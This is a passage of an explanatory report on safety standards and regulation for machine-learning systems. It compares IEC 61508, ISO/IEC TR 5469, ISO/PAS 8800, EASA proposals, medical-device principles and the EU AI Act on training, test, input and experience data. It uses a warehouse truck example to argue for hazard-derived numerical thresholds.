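On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Austin's count has most of them happening before, which is hard to reconcile with this unless there were many more in early 2026 or NHTSA is counting different incidents. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Austin cases.

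Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

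## What standards and laws require for each category

Very few of the checks described so far are currently compulsory for a manufacturer that sells the truck. A law binds everyone it covers. A standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and guidance is advisory. A draft is not binding, and its wording can still change.

Manufacturers still use the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, for functional safety in general. It has no rules for training data. A third edition is in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report on how AI fits with such standards. A technical specification with the same title, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

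Several industries also have their own documents. The automotive industry has ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules for machine learning, and the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Medical-device regulators have agreed on principles of good machine learning practice, and the UK's nuclear regulator has a report by Adelard on characterising AI.

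The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many industries at once. A European standard on data sets, prEN 18284, will support it.

| Rule | Status | Input data | Training data | Test data | Experience data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Relevant and representative, where the operator controls it | Relevant, representative, as complete and free of errors as possible | As for training data, and used for an independent evaluation | Logs, monitoring after sale, incident reports |
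| prEN 18284 | Draft (end of 2025) | Outside its brief | Quality and governance | Quality and governance | Outside its brief |
| IEC 61508, edition 2 | Voluntary standard | Sensor failure rates and self-tests | No rules | Tests of conventional software | Proven in use |
| IEC 61508, edition 3 | Draft, final vote closed | As in edition 2 | Left to TS 22440 in the 2025 draft | New requirements on regression testing | Revised annex on proven in use |
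| TR 5469 | Guidance | Hostile inputs, detection mechanisms | Data preparation, link to the hazard analysis | Limits of coverage, virtual and physical tests | Drift, monitoring, incident feedback |
| TS 22440 | Draft | Covers AI in safety functions generally | As for input data | As for input data | As for input data |
| PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Definition of the input space | Data set life cycle | Data set life cycle, component and system tests | Field data, retraining, re-approval |
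| EASA's proposals | Draft (end of 2025) | Defined operating domain | Data quality requirements | Independent of training data | Recording for continuous safety assessment |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft (end of 2025) | Defined operating domain | Data management | Data management | Model stays fixed in service |
| Good machine learning practice | Guidance | Users learn which inputs are acceptable | Representative of the patients | Independent of training data | Monitoring, control of retraining |
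| Adelard's nuclear report | Guidance (research report) | General nuclear rules for instruments | Does the work of a missing specification | Distinct from validation data | Learning in service probably not assurable |

### IEC 61508 and the class of a model

The final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed it as in development after that. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, it should be available in early 2027.

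The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. The third edition takes a different approach and refers to the technology classes in TR 5469, which ISO/IEC (2024) defines as follows:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
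- Class III is AI for which they can't find such methods either.

One product can contain more than one class. The software libraries that multiply the truck's numbers could be class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. The network that detects people is more likely to be class II or III.

A manufacturer needs to know the class before it can use the standard. The 2025 draft scope of Part 1 covered class I, and class II in combination with TS 22440. It did not cover class III software, although a note allowed a SIL for the hardware that runs it. Under that draft, the truck's manufacturer could have claimed SIL 2 for the computer but would have had no standard for the model. The 2025 draft of Part 3, on software, lists all three classes in a sentence that seems to be missing words, so manufacturers of class III systems will have to wait for the published text.

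Under these definitions, the class depends on the required failure rate as well as the type of network. If the truck's model has to meet SIL 2 by itself, the manufacturer probably has no way to get enough evidence before the first sale, which would make the model class III. With an independent laser scanner, the same model could have a much weaker requirement, making class II plausible. An assessor should therefore ask for the required failure rate before accepting a manufacturer's choice of class.

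TR 5469 also classifies AI by how it is used. The truck's model is at level A1 because it makes automatic decisions within a safety function. Level A2 covers uses such as diagnostics, where AI is part of the safety-related system but can't make the system's decisions. Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development, such as a program that searches for suspect labels. Such a program never runs on the truck, but its mistakes can reach the training data.

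Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. ISO/IEC's example is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The IET's option of confinement fits this level well, since the scanner stops the truck and the model only slows it down early. At level D, AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated it from that function, as they might for a program that plans the route to a shelf.

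TR 5469 gives only recommendations and explanations, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. TS 22440 is supposed to fill that gap. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples.

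TS 22440 is some way from complete. ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024, and DIN opened matching projects in February 2025. Part 3 is a committee draft, and comments on it closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps its reference to TS 22440 and is published before TS 22440 is finished, it will refer manufacturers of class II systems to an incomplete document.

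Two other changes in the third edition affect data. IEC has added requirements on regression testing, which suit a model that the manufacturer retrains every month. It has also given "data driven systems" a separate annex with guidance. In the 2010 edition, this phrase means systems that engineers configure with application data, such as the truck's detection threshold, rather than machine learning.

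### Data sets in PAS 8800

Car manufacturers have the most detailed document on data sets. PAS 8800 devotes a whole clause to them and gives each data set a life cycle of its own:

1. a safety analysis of the data set;
2. its requirements;
3. its design;
4. its implementation;
5. verification;
6. validation;
7. maintenance.

The safety analysis comes before the requirements, so a team that wrote its requirements to fit images it already owned would not be following the life cycle, even if it produced every document on the list.

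PAS 8800 also treats experience data differently from IEC 61508, whose proven-in-use rules let a manufacturer cite a component's good record in its favour. Under PAS 8800, manufacturers collect field data, evaluate the risk it reveals and periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument. The specification then covers retraining the model and validating, approving and deploying the new version. This is more useful for a model that changes often, because one recorded miss can show that a claim is false, even when years of successful stops would not be enough to establish it.

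The specification applies to series-production road vehicles, so it doesn't cover a truck used only inside a warehouse. The truck's manufacturer can still follow the specification's life cycle, and an assessor could reasonably ask why if it doesn't.

A publicly available specification (PAS) has a lower status than a full International Standard, and ISO has started work on a replacement for PAS 8800. ISO registered the project for general requirements, Part 2 of a new 8800 series, only on 7 October 2026, according to its entry *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. It registered the vocabulary the same day. In March, it had abandoned an earlier plan to add a second part to the PAS. Standards projects like these usually take two or three years, so PAS 8800 will probably remain the main reference until at least 2028. Work on a separate report on how to apply PAS 8800 began in June 2026, according to DIN's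 *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

### Aviation, medical devices and nuclear power

An aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so manufacturers have a strong reason to use the methods of showing compliance that EASA accepts. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposals for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The proposals build on a 2024 concept paper in which EASA asks applicants to define the operating domain, write requirements for data quality, keep the training, validation and test sets independent, and decide which data to record for in-service safety assessment.

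ED-324/ARP6983, which was still in preparation at the end of 2025, is meant to give companies a detailed process for the same job. Its first version covers only supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that don't change in service. The truck's model meets both conditions, but it would fall outside this version if it kept learning in the aisles, which is consistent with the IET's view of such systems.

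For medical devices, the regulators of the United States, Canada and the UK published ten guiding principles in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. Under the principle on test data, which is unusually specific, developers should consider every source of dependence between training and test sets, including the patients, the way the data was acquired and the site. For the truck, these correspond to the people, the camera and the warehouse. A random split of video frames would clearly fail this principle, although a developer could defend it under a rule that only required the sets to be independent.

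Another principle is that developers should use the best available methods to establish the reference answers. This would help with labels that a program extracted from hurried reports. The principles are guidance, but the FDA reviews many devices before sale and can ask a manufacturer how it dealt with each principle. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model within limits the FDA has already accepted.

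British nuclear regulation relies less on detailed rules. The site operator writes a safety case, and the regulator judges whether it is good enough. Adelard's report is research to inform that judgement and creates no new duty. It would still be hard for an operator to ignore, because it describes learning in service as probably infeasible to assure, and an inspector who has read that will expect a very good argument for using it.

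### Definitions and duties in the AI Act

The AI Act defines three of the IET's categories, and also validation data, which the IET leaves out:

- Training data is data for fitting a system's learnable parameters.
- Validation data is data for evaluating the trained system and for tuning its other settings and the learning process. It can be a separate set or part of the training set.
- Testing data is data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on sale or into service.
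- Input data is data that a system receives or acquires directly and on which it bases its output.

The Act therefore confirms that test images become validation data once developers use them to choose the detection threshold.

The word "validation" has one meaning in machine learning, another in functional safety, and a third in PAS 8800, where it names the step in which developers check a data set. If a contract specifies only "validation data", the supplier could deliver data that fits any of the three meanings.

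Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, including its geography. Ashmore and colleagues' example of German road signs in a system for British roads would not meet this requirement. Developers must document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, examine it for bias, and identify gaps and ways to address them. These requirements are similar to those in AMLAS, but the Act does not require a separate argument that the data requirements are sufficient.

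An operator who controls the input data must keep it relevant and sufficiently representative. If this rule covered the truck, the warehouse operator would have little basis for blaming the manufacturer for a lens left uncleaned for a year. Responsibility for glare from the loading door is harder to assign, because the operator controls the door and the manufacturer chose the camera.

The Act has no definition of experience data but imposes three duties that depend on it.

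High-risk systems must automatically log events, including those relevant to identifying risks. Providers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log that records only stops would be poor for identifying risks. The six-month minimum is also short for detecting seasonal drift, because an operator who deletes January's records in July can't compare them with the following January's.

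After sale, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This duty is a better basis for requiring radio badges or staged trials, because a provider that waits for misses to appear in the truck's own log is doing little active collection.

Providers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These include deaths and serious harm to health, but not a case where a visitor jumps aside unhurt. The most useful data on the truck would therefore stay with the manufacturer unless the authorities asked for it.

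The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the management of road traffic or electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU laws listed in the Act already regulate. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own legislation, which has to take the Act's requirements into account. The truck is machinery, which has its own EU regulation, so the manufacturer must check how the amended Act divides the duties between itself and that regulation.

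Developers have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently representative" means until a standard defines it. prEN 18284, which covers the quality and governance of data sets, is meant to do this. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, when the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were using faster procedures to get the main AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. Once the standard is finished, the European Commission must also cite it in the EU's Official Journal before a company that follows it can rely on a legal presumption of conformity.

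### Properties without numbers

None of these documents states how many people in dark coats a training set must contain, or what share of such people a model may miss. IEC 61508 limits the failure rate of a safety function but doesn't translate that limit into a requirement for images. ISO/IEC 5259 supplies formulas for data quality, and the Data Safety Guidance supplies levels of rigour, but the developers decide how much data is enough.

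The main reason, according to the introduction to ISO's PAS 8800, is that the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for an acceptably low risk. For example, BSI's car is allowed to miss a stop sign in one frame out of 20, because the next frame can correct the mistake, while the truck is allowed to miss only one person in ten million. A single figure for both would be either too loose to be useful for the truck or too strict for the car to meet.

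A numerical requirement can also make a data set worse. Suppose a standard required the share of each condition in a data set to be within 10% of its share in operation. One person in 10,000 at the warehouse wears a dark coat, so a training set with 100,000 images of people would have to contain between 9 and 11 such images. The developers could not add the 1,000 extra images that the model needs to tell a coat from a tarpaulin. The same rule would make sense for a representative test set, which is used to estimate the miss rate in the warehouse. A standard therefore needs different numerical definitions of "representative" for different categories, and it should not require a stress test set to be representative.

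Developers can also meet a number without meeting its purpose, as with the 10,000 images of an empty road.

The objection to this flexibility is that it lets the company with the most to gain from a low standard set that standard. Suppose the truck's model misses 5% of people in dark coats, and the developers then write that up to 5% is acceptable. Without a figure in the rules, an assessor can call this unreasonable but can't point to a clause it breaks. Two assessors may reach opposite verdicts on the same data, and the manufacturer can choose which assessor to use.

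Careful companies suffer as well. One manufacturer might stage 3,000 encounters with people in dark coats while a competitor stages 200 and calls the result sufficient. If neither model misses anybody, both reports show a perfect score. But 200 encounters support only a miss rate below about 1.5%, which would allow

10 × 1/10,000 × 0.015 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

dangerous failures per hour, fifteen times the truck's limit. The competitor has saved a lot of money, and a customer reading the two reports may not notice the difference.

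The case against a universal number for data seems convincing to this extent: nobody could choose one that suits every system. But it doesn't follow that a manufacturer should be free to choose any number it likes. A standard could instead prescribe how to derive the threshold from the hazard. For the truck, the largest share of people that the model may miss in a condition is

10⁻⁶ ÷ (10 × share of encounters in that condition).

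For dark coats, this gives a limit of one missed person in 1,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. For half-hidden people, who make up 1% of encounters, the limit is one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 encounters. These figures understate the testing needed, because each assumes that a single condition gets the whole allowance. If ten conditions shared it equally, the developers would need ten times as many encounters for each.

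The same method would produce different thresholds for a different warehouse, speed or SIL, so ISO's argument about variety is not an objection to it. The method would also expose an unrealistic claim early. A manufacturer that has to write "300,000 encounters" in its test plan will probably consider a laser scanner. The method wouldn't help with the plastic curtain or anything else missing from the list of conditions, which is a good reason to keep the rules' broad wording alongside the numbers.

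Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, and Article 15 requires them to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The developers of the 5% model therefore could not lawfully choose their threshold after seeing the result, but they could choose 5% in advance if they could argue that it was appropriate to the intended purpose. The Act sets no confidence level, so it leaves open whether 200 encounters are enough.

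Regulators could also cap the reliability that anyone may claim, as the British nuclear guidelines do at 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They could set such a cap without knowing anything about coats or warehouses. If it applied to trained models, the truck's manufacturer would have to add another safeguard, most likely a scanner. A company that really had collected 30 million good encounters would get no credit for them, but few companies have that many, and the cap would probably prevent more mistakes than it caused.
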